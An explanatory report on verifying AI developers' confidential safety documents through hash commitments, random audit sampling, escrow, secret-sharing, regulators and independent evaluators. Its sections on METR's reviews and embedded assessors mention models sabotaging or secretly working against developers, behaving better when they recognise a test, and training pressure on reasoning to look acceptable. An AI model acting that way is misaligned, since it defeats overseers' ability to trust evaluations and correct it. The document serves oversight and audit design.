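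A fixed publication date works for material that becomes less sensitive with time, such as details of a software flaw, which are much less dangerous once people have installed the fix. Instructions for making a nerve agent stay dangerous, so if paragraph 4 contained them, D could never safely publish it.

For such material, D can open the commitment only to a regulator or an auditor. Auditor A would receive the text and salts, recompute the hashes, read the hidden paragraphs and sign its conclusion. The hospital would then have to trust A, but if D showed A a different annex, the hashes would not match.

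A may not have time to read everything. *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers* (El Khatabi, 2026) proposes a format in which a company commits to batches of records and can later open selected ones to an auditor. El Khatabi cautions that a successful check gives no information about the unopened batches or about whether the records are true. If D chose which batches to open, it could avoid the bad ones.

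A random draw would take that choice away from D. nocherry, a specification for publishing commitments, describes a benchmark author who commits to 500 test cases at once and sets the probability that each will be opened. The next value from a public source of random numbers then determines which cases the author must reveal. D could do the same with its 500 prompts. It would commit separately to each record, made up of a prompt, M's answer and D's marking of that answer, and open the selected records only to A.

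Suppose M refused 435 prompts and D marked another 50 answers as refusals to reach 485. If each record has a 10% chance of selection, A would receive about 50 records. The chance that A receives none of the false records is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If D had falsified only five, the chance of missing them all would be 59%.

D would have to file its commitments in a public log before the draw. Otherwise it could keep making new ones until a draw happened to miss the false records. The draw also works only if A can recognise a false record. A could easily spot an answer that gives dangerous instructions but is labelled "refused". But if D had replaced M's real answers with invented refusals before making the commitments, every record A opened would look correct.

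## Where the full documents are kept and who can read them

The hashes in Developer D's signed statement will help in a dispute only if someone has kept the full annex and its salts and whoever needs them can get them. Under the US state laws described above, D may have the only complete copy. The Illinois legislation lets D require its auditor to read the material on D's premises and take no copies. D could deposit a copy with a regulator or with an escrow agent, a neutral company that stores material under a contract and releases it when stated conditions are met.

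### Three possible custodians

| | Developer | Regulator | Escrow agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand access? | Courts, and any auditor or official with a legal right to the text | Its own authorised staff, courts, and other agencies where the law allows sharing | Courts, and anyone the contract names once its conditions are met |
| What stops alteration? | Only hashes that D has already published or filed | D no longer controls the copy, but officials do | D no longer controls the copy, but the agent does |
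| What would a breach expose? | One company's documents | Documents from every developer that files | Documents from every client |
| What if the custodian fails? | A buyer or liquidator may discard the records | The legislature may end the programme and leave the files without an owner | The files need a successor, which the contract should name |

Leaving the annex with D avoids creating another copy that could be stolen, and D already has to guard its model weights. But D has the strongest motive to get rid of an embarrassing document. Published hashes would let a reader detect a changed paragraph but not recover deleted text. The Illinois act also has no rule on who keeps the records if D closes.

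A regulator can compare different developers' documents and act on what it finds. However, a foreign government may not trust a regulator in D's home country to report problems with a leading national company.

Software buyers have used escrow for decades. A supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to the buyer if the supplier goes out of business. D's escrow contract could require the agent to release the annex to the Illinois Attorney General on written request, or to whoever takes over Model M if D becomes insolvent. None of the AI laws described so far provides for escrow, so D would choose and pay the agent. The agent might never open the deposit, so missing material could go unnoticed. Some software escrow firms offer to check deposits for an extra fee.

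D can reduce its dependence on any one custodian by encrypting the deposited copy and splitting the key. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. D picks a random slope, 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives each holder one point on the line:

- the escrow agent gets (1, 10);
- the regulator gets (2, 13);
- Auditor A gets (3, 16).

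Any two holders can recover the key. Between the agent's point and A's, y rises by 6 while x rises by 2, so the slope is 3. Moving back one step from the agent's point gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. One point is not enough to find the key, because a line through it could start anywhere. Real systems use remainders after division by a very large prime number, which ensures that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

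To read the annex, a thief would then need the encrypted file and two of the three shares. If one holder closed, the other two could still open the annex. Any two holders could also open it without D's consent, so D may want the contract to limit when they can.

### The 2024 break-in at CISA

An attack on the US government's Chemical Security Assessment Tool in January 2024 illustrates the risks of central storage. Chemical plants used the tool, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to report which hazardous chemicals they held, how they stored them, where their security was weak and what alarms and barriers they had. They also submitted personal details of people who needed access to restricted areas, so that the government could check them for terrorist ties. Like D's redacted paragraphs, much of this information could help someone cause serious harm.

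According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intrusion lasted from 23 to 26 January. The intruder installed a web shell, a hidden program for running commands remotely, on an Ivanti network device and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed on 26 January and took the system offline. It found no evidence that the intruder had got beyond the device or copied any data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access did not include the keys. CISA still could not rule out unauthorised access. The attack counted as a major incident under federal law because of the number of people and organisations potentially affected.

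The case is therefore weak evidence that central storage leads to actual leaks, and the findings come from the department that ran the system. It is better evidence that such a store can be neglected. Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* reports that the chemical-security programme had expired in July 2023, six months before the attack. CISA later offered identity protection to people whose details plants had submitted as early as December 2015, which suggests it still held records more than eight years old.

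CISA also took 146 days after discovering the intrusion to warn depositors, in a letter dated 20 June (CISA, 2024). The attack had been public for three months by then (The Record, *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*). CISA had no contact details for the people the government had vetted, so it asked the plants to notify them.

A store for AI developers' documents should therefore set a date for deleting or returning each file and a deadline for telling depositors about a breach, and it should keep decryption keys off machines connected to the internet. Even these precautions may not be enough for the most dangerous material. A chemical plant can change its locks and alarms if details of them leak, but D could not undo a leak of paragraph 4 of its annex if that paragraph contained instructions for a nerve agent. D would then have good reason to keep that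 paragraph out of any shared store and deposit the rest.

### The parts of a confidential repository

A confidential repository holds the full versions of documents published only in part and restricts who can read them. A regulator or an escrow agent could run one. Suppose D deposits its six-paragraph annex in March 2027. A well-designed repository would handle it as follows.

1. **Encrypted upload.** D's computer encrypts the paragraphs and salts before sending them, using the repository's public key. The repository keeps the matching private key on a machine that is not connected to the internet. Someone who breaks into the upload server finds only encrypted files.
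2. **Signed receipt.** On the isolated machine, the repository decrypts the annex, recomputes the six hashes and compares them with the list in D's published statement. If they match, it signs a dated receipt that includes the hash of that list. A hash of the encrypted file would be useless to a hospital, which has nothing to compare it with.
3. **Need-to-know access.** Each paragraph has its own key. An official investigating D's compute declaration can open paragraph 5, on training operations, without seeing the hazardous prompts in paragraph 2. Opening the most sensitive paragraphs takes two people.
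4. **Access record.** Every time someone opens a paragraph, the system records who did so, when and why. It stores these records on a separate machine and regularly files a hash of them in a transparency log, so that an intruder or a dishonest official cannot quietly erase an entry. The records themselves stay confidential, because a series of visits by the Attorney General's staff would reveal an investigation.
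5. **Yes-or-no answers.** The hospital sends the hash of the list in D's statement and asks whether the full text is on file. The repository signs and dates its answer. It accepts only exact hashes, so a competitor cannot discover an unannounced model by asking about "Developer D, Model N".

A "no" could mean that D never filed the annex or filed a different version. The hospital should send D the signed answer and ask for an explanation. A "yes" shows that the repository had the matching text on that date, so D can no longer destroy the only copy. But the text could still be false, and perhaps nobody has read it. The answer would be more useful if it also gave the document's status, such as "received", "checked against evidence" or "failed a check".

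### CISA's repository for software attestations

The US government once planned to publish results of this kind for signed statements about software security. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, to restrict those agencies to software from producers that attest that they follow secure development practices. OMB did so in memorandum M-22-18 of September 2022. Each attestation had to name the producer, describe the products covered and confirm that the producer followed the practices listed on a standard form (Executive Office of the President, 2022). The agency buying the software kept the attestation unless the producer had published it.

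Agencies could accept a producer's signed attestation without collecting supporting evidence. Mayer Brown's *OMB Announces Requirements for Ensuring the Integrity of Software* (2022) explains that they could request evidence as needed, such as a list of a product's components, and could require an outside assessment if the product was critical enough.

In memorandum M-23-16, OMB postponed the deadlines for collecting attestations. Agencies had three months after the standard form's approval to collect them for critical software and six months for other software. CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024) records that CISA and OMB released the form on 11 March 2024, so the deadlines fell in about June and September 2024. The repository opened a week after the form's release, less than two months after the break-in at the chemical system.

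CISA said producers could upload both forms and evidence to the repository. Users needed an account with multifactor login. The government's data catalogue lists *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)* as non-public. A hospital buying the same software could not look up whether the producer had filed a form.

On 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden signed an order to have the attestations checked. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), noted that some producers had committed to good practices but left well-known, exploitable flaws unfixed. It planned the following changes:

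- Producers would submit machine-readable attestations, high-level evidence to support them and a list of their customers among civilian federal agencies.
- CISA would check that every form was complete and continuously test a sample of them against the evidence.
- Producers could respond if CISA found a problem.
- The National Cyber Director would publish the results of these tests, naming the producer and the software version, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

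CISA's checks depended on a change to federal purchasing rules. Under the order's timetable, the council that sets those rules had until about 15 June 2025 to review the proposed wording, and CISA's programme was due 30 days after any change. On 6 June, before the programme was due, President Trump deleted the plan in a later order, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025).

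Trump's order left the 2022 attestation requirement in place, but OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must now develop their own assurance policies but may still use the attestation form.

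The Biden and Trump administrations both thought the forms gave too little assurance. Biden's responded by adding checks, and Trump's by dropping the requirement. There appears to be no public count of how many forms producers filed or how many of those forms officials checked against evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how often the forms were accurate.

A signed form can still deter lying, because knowingly making a false statement to the US government can be a crime, but the deterrent is weak if nobody checks the forms. If CISA had checked a random 5% of forms each year, a producer with a false form would have had a 14% chance of being checked within three years. Even then, CISA would have compared the form with evidence the producer chose and uploaded, and such a check is more likely to expose carelessness than deliberate fraud.

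The lack of checks also made the programme hard to defend. Producers had to fill in the forms from the start, but the tests that might have shown a benefit never began. State agencies that collect AI developers' documents could face the same criticism. The Illinois act requires officials to review reports of critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to test developers' other filings against evidence. If D tells the hospital that it has filed everything the law requires, the hospital should ask who has checked the filings and what they were checked against.

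### How the EU AI Office receives and protects documents

In the EU, developers send some of their full documents to the regulator. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* instructs them to use a platform called EU SEND. They use it to notify the AI Office of models with systemic risk, report serious incidents, and submit the safety frameworks and model reports that the code of practice requires. Companies that have not signed the code instead use the platform to explain how they will comply with the EU AI Act.

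The Commission's competition department uses the same platform. According to the European Commission's *EU SEND*, the platform encrypts messages, requires two-factor login and keeps transmissions traceable. It also uses checksums, short values calculated from a file, to detect changes to the contents in transit. The department accepts up to 4 GB per transmission, which is enough for reports and test records but too little for the weights of most large models.

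The European Commission has stricter rules for its own evaluations of models and for cases that could lead to a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, requires documents sent digitally to carry a qualified electronic signature, the personal counterpart of an organisation's qualified seal. The Commission treats a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, and as not received if it cannot verify the signature. The acknowledgement does not have to include the document's hash, so D might not be able to use it to show a hospital which version D sent. These signature rules do not appear to cover routine filings, such as the risk report D would submit when it releases M.

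Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Authorities may request only data that they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. Prompt deletion would reduce the risk that old records pile up, as they apparently did in CISA's chemical system. But the deletion rule also makes the AI Office an unreliable archive, because the office might delete its copy of D's risk report years before a dispute arises.

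An opinion piece on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 sets too high a threshold for regulators. An official said in March 2026 that larger providers had hesitated to share information with the AI Office (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It has since sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

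People outside the AI Office can also read some of the material. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It first assesses whether they can keep the information secure, and it may dismiss any who don't. If D's documents are part of a case against a rival developer, the rival's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read them without redactions once the Commission issues its preliminary findings. The Commission must know the names of these lawyers and experts in advance, and they may not share the contents with the rival's own staff.

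In such a case the Commission can require D to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it has removed. If D does not respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This gives D more reason to redact carefully than the Illinois rules do, because D could lose protection for information if it justifies the secrecy poorly.

The hospital has no comparable right to read the file. The Commission's page on submissions offers no way to ask whether a particular document has arrived. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but finding M on that list would not confirm that D had filed its risk report.

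### Confidential channels in US states

Illinois will receive much less than the AI Office does. Once the act takes effect, large developers must send Illinois summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The state emergency management agency must create a confidential way to submit them. The agency and the Attorney General must protect the summaries from unauthorised access and restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

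The act does not specify encryption, hashed receipts or an access record, but the agency could adopt all three. D would keep the full assessments. The state's public list of developers shows only whether D has filed its disclosure statement.

California's SB 53 similarly requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept confidential summaries and limit who reads them. SB 53 is already in force, but New York's reporting rules do not apply yet.

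None of these summaries would let a state official recompute the hashes of D's annex. A hospital that wants someone independent of D to hold a copy would have to negotiate for that when it buys access to M. Its contract could require D to deposit the annex and salts with an escrow agent, which would recompute the hashes and send the hospital a signed receipt. The contract could also specify when the agent must release the annex and name a second agent to take over if the first one closes.

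## Reading an auditor's certificate

An escrow agent can confirm that Developer D's full annex exists, but someone has to read the annex to check that it supports D's claims about Model M. A trusted outsider can read it confidentially and sign a public conclusion. Auditors have checked company accounts this way since the 19th century, examining books that competitors never see and signing opinions that anyone can read. D's auditor should have less reason than D to hide a bad result.

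In its March 2027 statement, D reports only that Auditor A found it "substantially compliant". Suppose the hospital gets the certificate directly from A and checks nine things.

| Item | A's certificate | What the hospital should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | D's compliance with California's SB 53 and with its own safety framework | A did not examine M's answers to the 500 prompts |
| Period | 1 July to 31 December 2026 | D tested M in February 2027 |
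| Standard | SB 53, D's framework and A's own procedures | Another auditor could use different procedures |
| Evidence seen | Unredacted framework; 6 interviews; 20 of D's 80 risk decisions; a signed statement from managers | D chose whom A interviewed |
| Access refused | Staff messages and security logs | A could not compare what managers told it with what staff wrote at the time |
| Level of assurance | Limited | A did less work than a full audit requires |
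| Exceptions | 2 of the 20 decisions lacked an approval that D's framework requires | D's own statement leaves this out |
| Conflicts of interest | A's parent company resells D's models | A has a commercial reason to keep D happy |
| Signature | Lead auditor's name and A's digital signature, 5 March 2027 | A's key needs the same four checks as D's |

The certificate is genuine and favourable, but it does not support D's count of 485 refusals, because A examined D's procedures over a period that ended before D ran the test. D mentions the audit beside the count, so a hurried reader could assume that A had confirmed the count too.

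The hospital should also ask what the two decisions without approval concerned, because releasing a model without approval is worse than updating a manual without it. If A picked its 20 decisions at random, the best estimate is that 8 of the 80 lacked approval. Even a sample with no missing approvals would have left some doubt. If 4 of the 80 decisions had lacked approval, a random sample of 20 would have missed all of them about 31% of the time. Neither calculation holds if D picked the sample.

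If the "access refused" entry is empty, the developer may have shown the auditor everything, or the auditor may have asked for very little. The auditor can show which is true by listing its requests as well as the refusals.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors distinguish two levels of assurance, and the wording of the conclusion usually shows which one applies. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as "D complied in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor relies mostly on interviews and analysis, and concludes only that nothing came to its attention to suggest that D had not complied. Limited assurance involves less work, so the auditor is less likely to notice a problem. Even reasonable assurance can't rule out fraud, especially if several managers forge records together.

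"Material" means important enough to affect readers' decisions. A found two missing approvals and still reached a favourable conclusion, so it must have judged them immaterial. An auditor who finds a material problem, or cannot get important evidence, should qualify the conclusion with words such as "except for", give an adverse one, or decline to give one.

Some audits produce one report for customers and another for the public, such as SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports, which follow rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Both cover a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A SOC 2 Type 1 report assesses the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually 3 to 12 months. The Type 2 report lists each test and its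 result, including failures, so companies normally show it only to current and prospective customers under a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 3 report gives the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests, and anyone may read it.

The hospital should ask D for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which could help it judge whether D would protect patient data. A journalist will usually be able to get only the public version, SOC 3. Neither report covers whether M gives dangerous answers. But the two reports are a useful example of how to handle secret evidence, because the auditor issues the public version itself, whereas in Illinois D will redact the auditor's report.

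An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's procedures, not its models. The certifier checks that the organisation has a policy, assigned responsibilities, procedures for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits and regular management reviews. The organisation selects controls from a list and must justify any it leaves out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

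The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded, has proposed a scale for frontier AI. In "Frontier AI Auditing", Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the developer. They recommend the first level as a general baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The accountants' two levels mainly reflect how much evidence the auditor gathered, while AVERI's also reflect how much the auditor had to take on the developer's word. A relied on a signed statement from D's managers and saw no staff messages, so it could hardly claim more than AAL-1.

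### What an Illinois audit must include

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Companies that become large frontier developers after the duty starts in 2028 have 90 days before it applies to them. Besides the verdict on substantial compliance and the lead auditor's signature, the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor's report to include:

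- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible for them;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed.

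These contents cover most of the hospital's nine items but leave out the period and the level of assurance. The act also doesn't expressly require a list of refused requests. However, the auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, so a serious refusal would break the act, and the auditor should report it as a deviation.

The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and redactions. The deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents are in a different section, so D could miss one and still receive a favourable audit report that year. However, the auditor would have to check whether D followed the incident procedures in its own framework.

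Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which normally means the rules for auditing company accounts. No comparable rules exist for frontier-model safety. The act also does not define "substantially".

Under the act's independence rules, neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The act does not specify whether a resale contract like the one between D and A's parent company would count as a financial interest. The report must disclose the conflicts of interest of anyone who worked on the audit, but the act does not clearly require it to disclose the firm's own.

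Besides requiring A to read documents on site and make no copies, D may restrict note-taking and impose confidentiality. These limits make sense for the hazardous prompts in D's annex. But if someone challenges A's conclusion in 2031, A may have no papers to defend it with. D could reduce this problem by letting A record the salted hash of each document A reads, so a court could later confirm which version A read.

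### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In published reports, Anthropic argues that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe is very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports using unpublished evidence. The reviews show what an outsider with access can find, though they aren't audits under any law.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the full text and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered:

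- what kind of material Anthropic had hidden, and how much;
- whether the published reasons were sound;
- whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's;
- whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be confident that redactions had not affected the rest of the text.

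METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR thought those labels appropriate overall, although one passage was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have labelled it "public safety and operational security". In METR's view, publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm and added little to public understanding of the risk, but Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

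METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published other information that Anthropic shared with it privately but left out of the report. A developer can avoid an awkward redaction by never putting the material in the document.

The reviews also changed the reports. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not directly trained the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain confidential. To test them, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but it had completed only one interview when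 it published, which is limited evidence. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power over an earlier model.

An auditor's favourable conclusion can rest on evidence that the developer did not provide. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. However, they found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said they would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. They relied on METR's own tests and on the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use.

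Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so an answer from someone who put the chance at 45% would have counted as evidence against the danger. Five people initially gave higher answers. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. If D summarised such a review as "an independent evaluator agreed that the risk is very low", the summary would be accurate but leave out most of what the evaluator found.

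The hospital also needs to know which version of a report the reviewer read. After Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections and published both its original and its updated review. METR based its updated review of the report on automated research on changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) promised another update if the actual changes materially affected its opinion. A reviewer can avoid confusion by including the hash of the file it examined.

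METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, uses a shorter statement. It says that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. A could add a similar sentence to its certificate without revealing anything in D's annex.

### Anthropic's proposal for mandatory reviews

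In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring similar reviews by law. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the proposal in its analysis of SB 813. Developers would regularly have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would then publish a review of the report's evidence and reasoning, stating any disagreement with the key claims and whether the redactions were appropriate and material.

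An appropriate redaction can still hide something important. D may have a good reason to hide a method for making M give dangerous answers, but readers need to know whether that method undermines D's conclusion. An evaluator could tell them without describing the method. The Illinois act does not require the auditor to say whether an appropriate redaction hides something important.

Anthropic also proposed that evaluators should not copy, retain or disclose confidential information, but should otherwise generally be free to publish, including about concerns with the developer's conduct during the review. Its own agreements with METR that spring were more restrictive, giving Anthropic a general right to veto publication.

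Reviews also remain optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of investors that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a company instead of reviewing only what it sends them. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with the consulting company Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch models being trained, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. They could therefore notice a problem that nobody had written into a report. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators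 should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access that month. On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
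| Goodfire | Analysing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

OpenAI says assessors will receive some of the same internal resources as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's premises and a plan to share the findings with the public as well as the company.

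Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

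Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. The restriction on conversations matters most for bad news, because employees may avoid a conversation if they know the company will hear about it. During the 2025 review, Anthropic let METR contact employees privately, yet METR completed only one interview before publishing. A certificate should therefore report how many people the evaluator spoke to, who chose them and whether managers were present.

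A hospital should also read "embedded" as a description of where evaluators worked, not as a level of assurance. Transluce could do excellent work on OpenAI's alignment tests without learning anything about how the company protects its model weights.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a separate business relationship, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the day of the announcement, asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and that their payment not depend on their findings. Accenture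 would probably not meet the first condition.

Anthropic defends direct payment on the grounds that the work is urgent, and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Supporters of direct payment can also point out that companies pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors face controls that AI auditors mostly don't. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and barred those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

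METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from AI companies or their employees. It still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also disclosed to NPR's readers that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties are a reason to want a second evaluator with different ties, but they don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and its reviews criticise Anthropic's evidence in detail.

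### A small field with immature tests

Finding that second evaluator may be hard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. A strict ban on personal ties could exclude most qualified evaluators. Disclosure and waiting periods between jobs are less drastic, and OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors address both.

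Accounting and certification firms could add capacity. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that technical evaluators understand how models behave, that assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. This division of labour is plausible, but Desai is an interested party because her company, Schellman, sells AI assurance services. She also criticises the White House accord for not defining who qualifies as an independent assessor. She sees promise in a joint offering that combines SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents and quarterly retesting.

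Evaluators often have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and received four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, warns that evaluators often need at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power. The hospital should look for the number of business days in the certificate, because an auditor who had four may have run out of time before finding a problem.

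More time would not fix the limitations of the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the settings where the model was tested. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, which was METR's main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. However, Mallen thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

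These problems affect some certificates more than others. A can count missing approvals reliably even if nobody knows how to measure a model's hidden aims. If A had certified that M was safe, the hospital would need to see how A had tested M and what those tests could have missed.

### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators see confidential material, so a developer has a legitimate reason to check their reports for leaks, but it might also remove criticism. Anthropic did not change METR's 2025 review. In March 2026 it had METR reword one minor point that revealed too much about how training had changed between two models. METR confirmed that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail. Anthropic did not redact the review published in May, which called the company's evidence inadequate.

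Anthropic's right to veto both 2026 reviews was a more serious restriction. Anthropic let the critical reviews appear, so there is no sign that it abused the veto. But readers cannot tell how many reviews a company has blocked. If D commissioned three reviews and vetoed two, the hospital would see one favourable review and might think it was the only one. METR says the veto existed because the process was at a pilot stage, and it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

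Anthropic also let METR disclose throughout that it was conducting the reviews, which made a veto harder to hide. A could go further by filing a signed notice in a transparency log on the day it starts work. The notice would name D and state what is being audited and the date by which A expects to publish. If that date passed without a certificate, the hospital would know to ask both companies what had happened.

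## Tying a test result to the model in use

An honest certificate for Model M will mislead the hospital if M is no longer the model answering its questions. Suppose Developer D asks Auditor A to run a new refusal test in April 2027, and M refuses 485 of the 500 confidential prompts A wrote. The hospital uses M over the internet, so D controls which model handles each request. In June, D could update M or send the hospital's questions to a cheaper model, and the hospital would still see the name "M".

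A hosted model can change even when its weights stay the same, because it also depends on its system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every request), its filters against misuse, the sources it searches, its settings, the serving software and the hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that developers routinely change all of these, often for good reasons such as repairing a safeguard. Developers may also give some users a different version while testing an update, and other companies may host modified copies under the same name.

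A developer's own version labels do not reliably tie a test result to the model in use. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names. They recorded 69,600 values of a field that OpenAI had described as identifying the configuration behind each response. No name had a stable value. Even the steadiest, a version of GPT-4o dated 13 May 2024, returned 37 different values, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of responses. GPT-4.1 returned 223. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field covers, so a relying party can't tell whether a new value means different weights or just a different machine.

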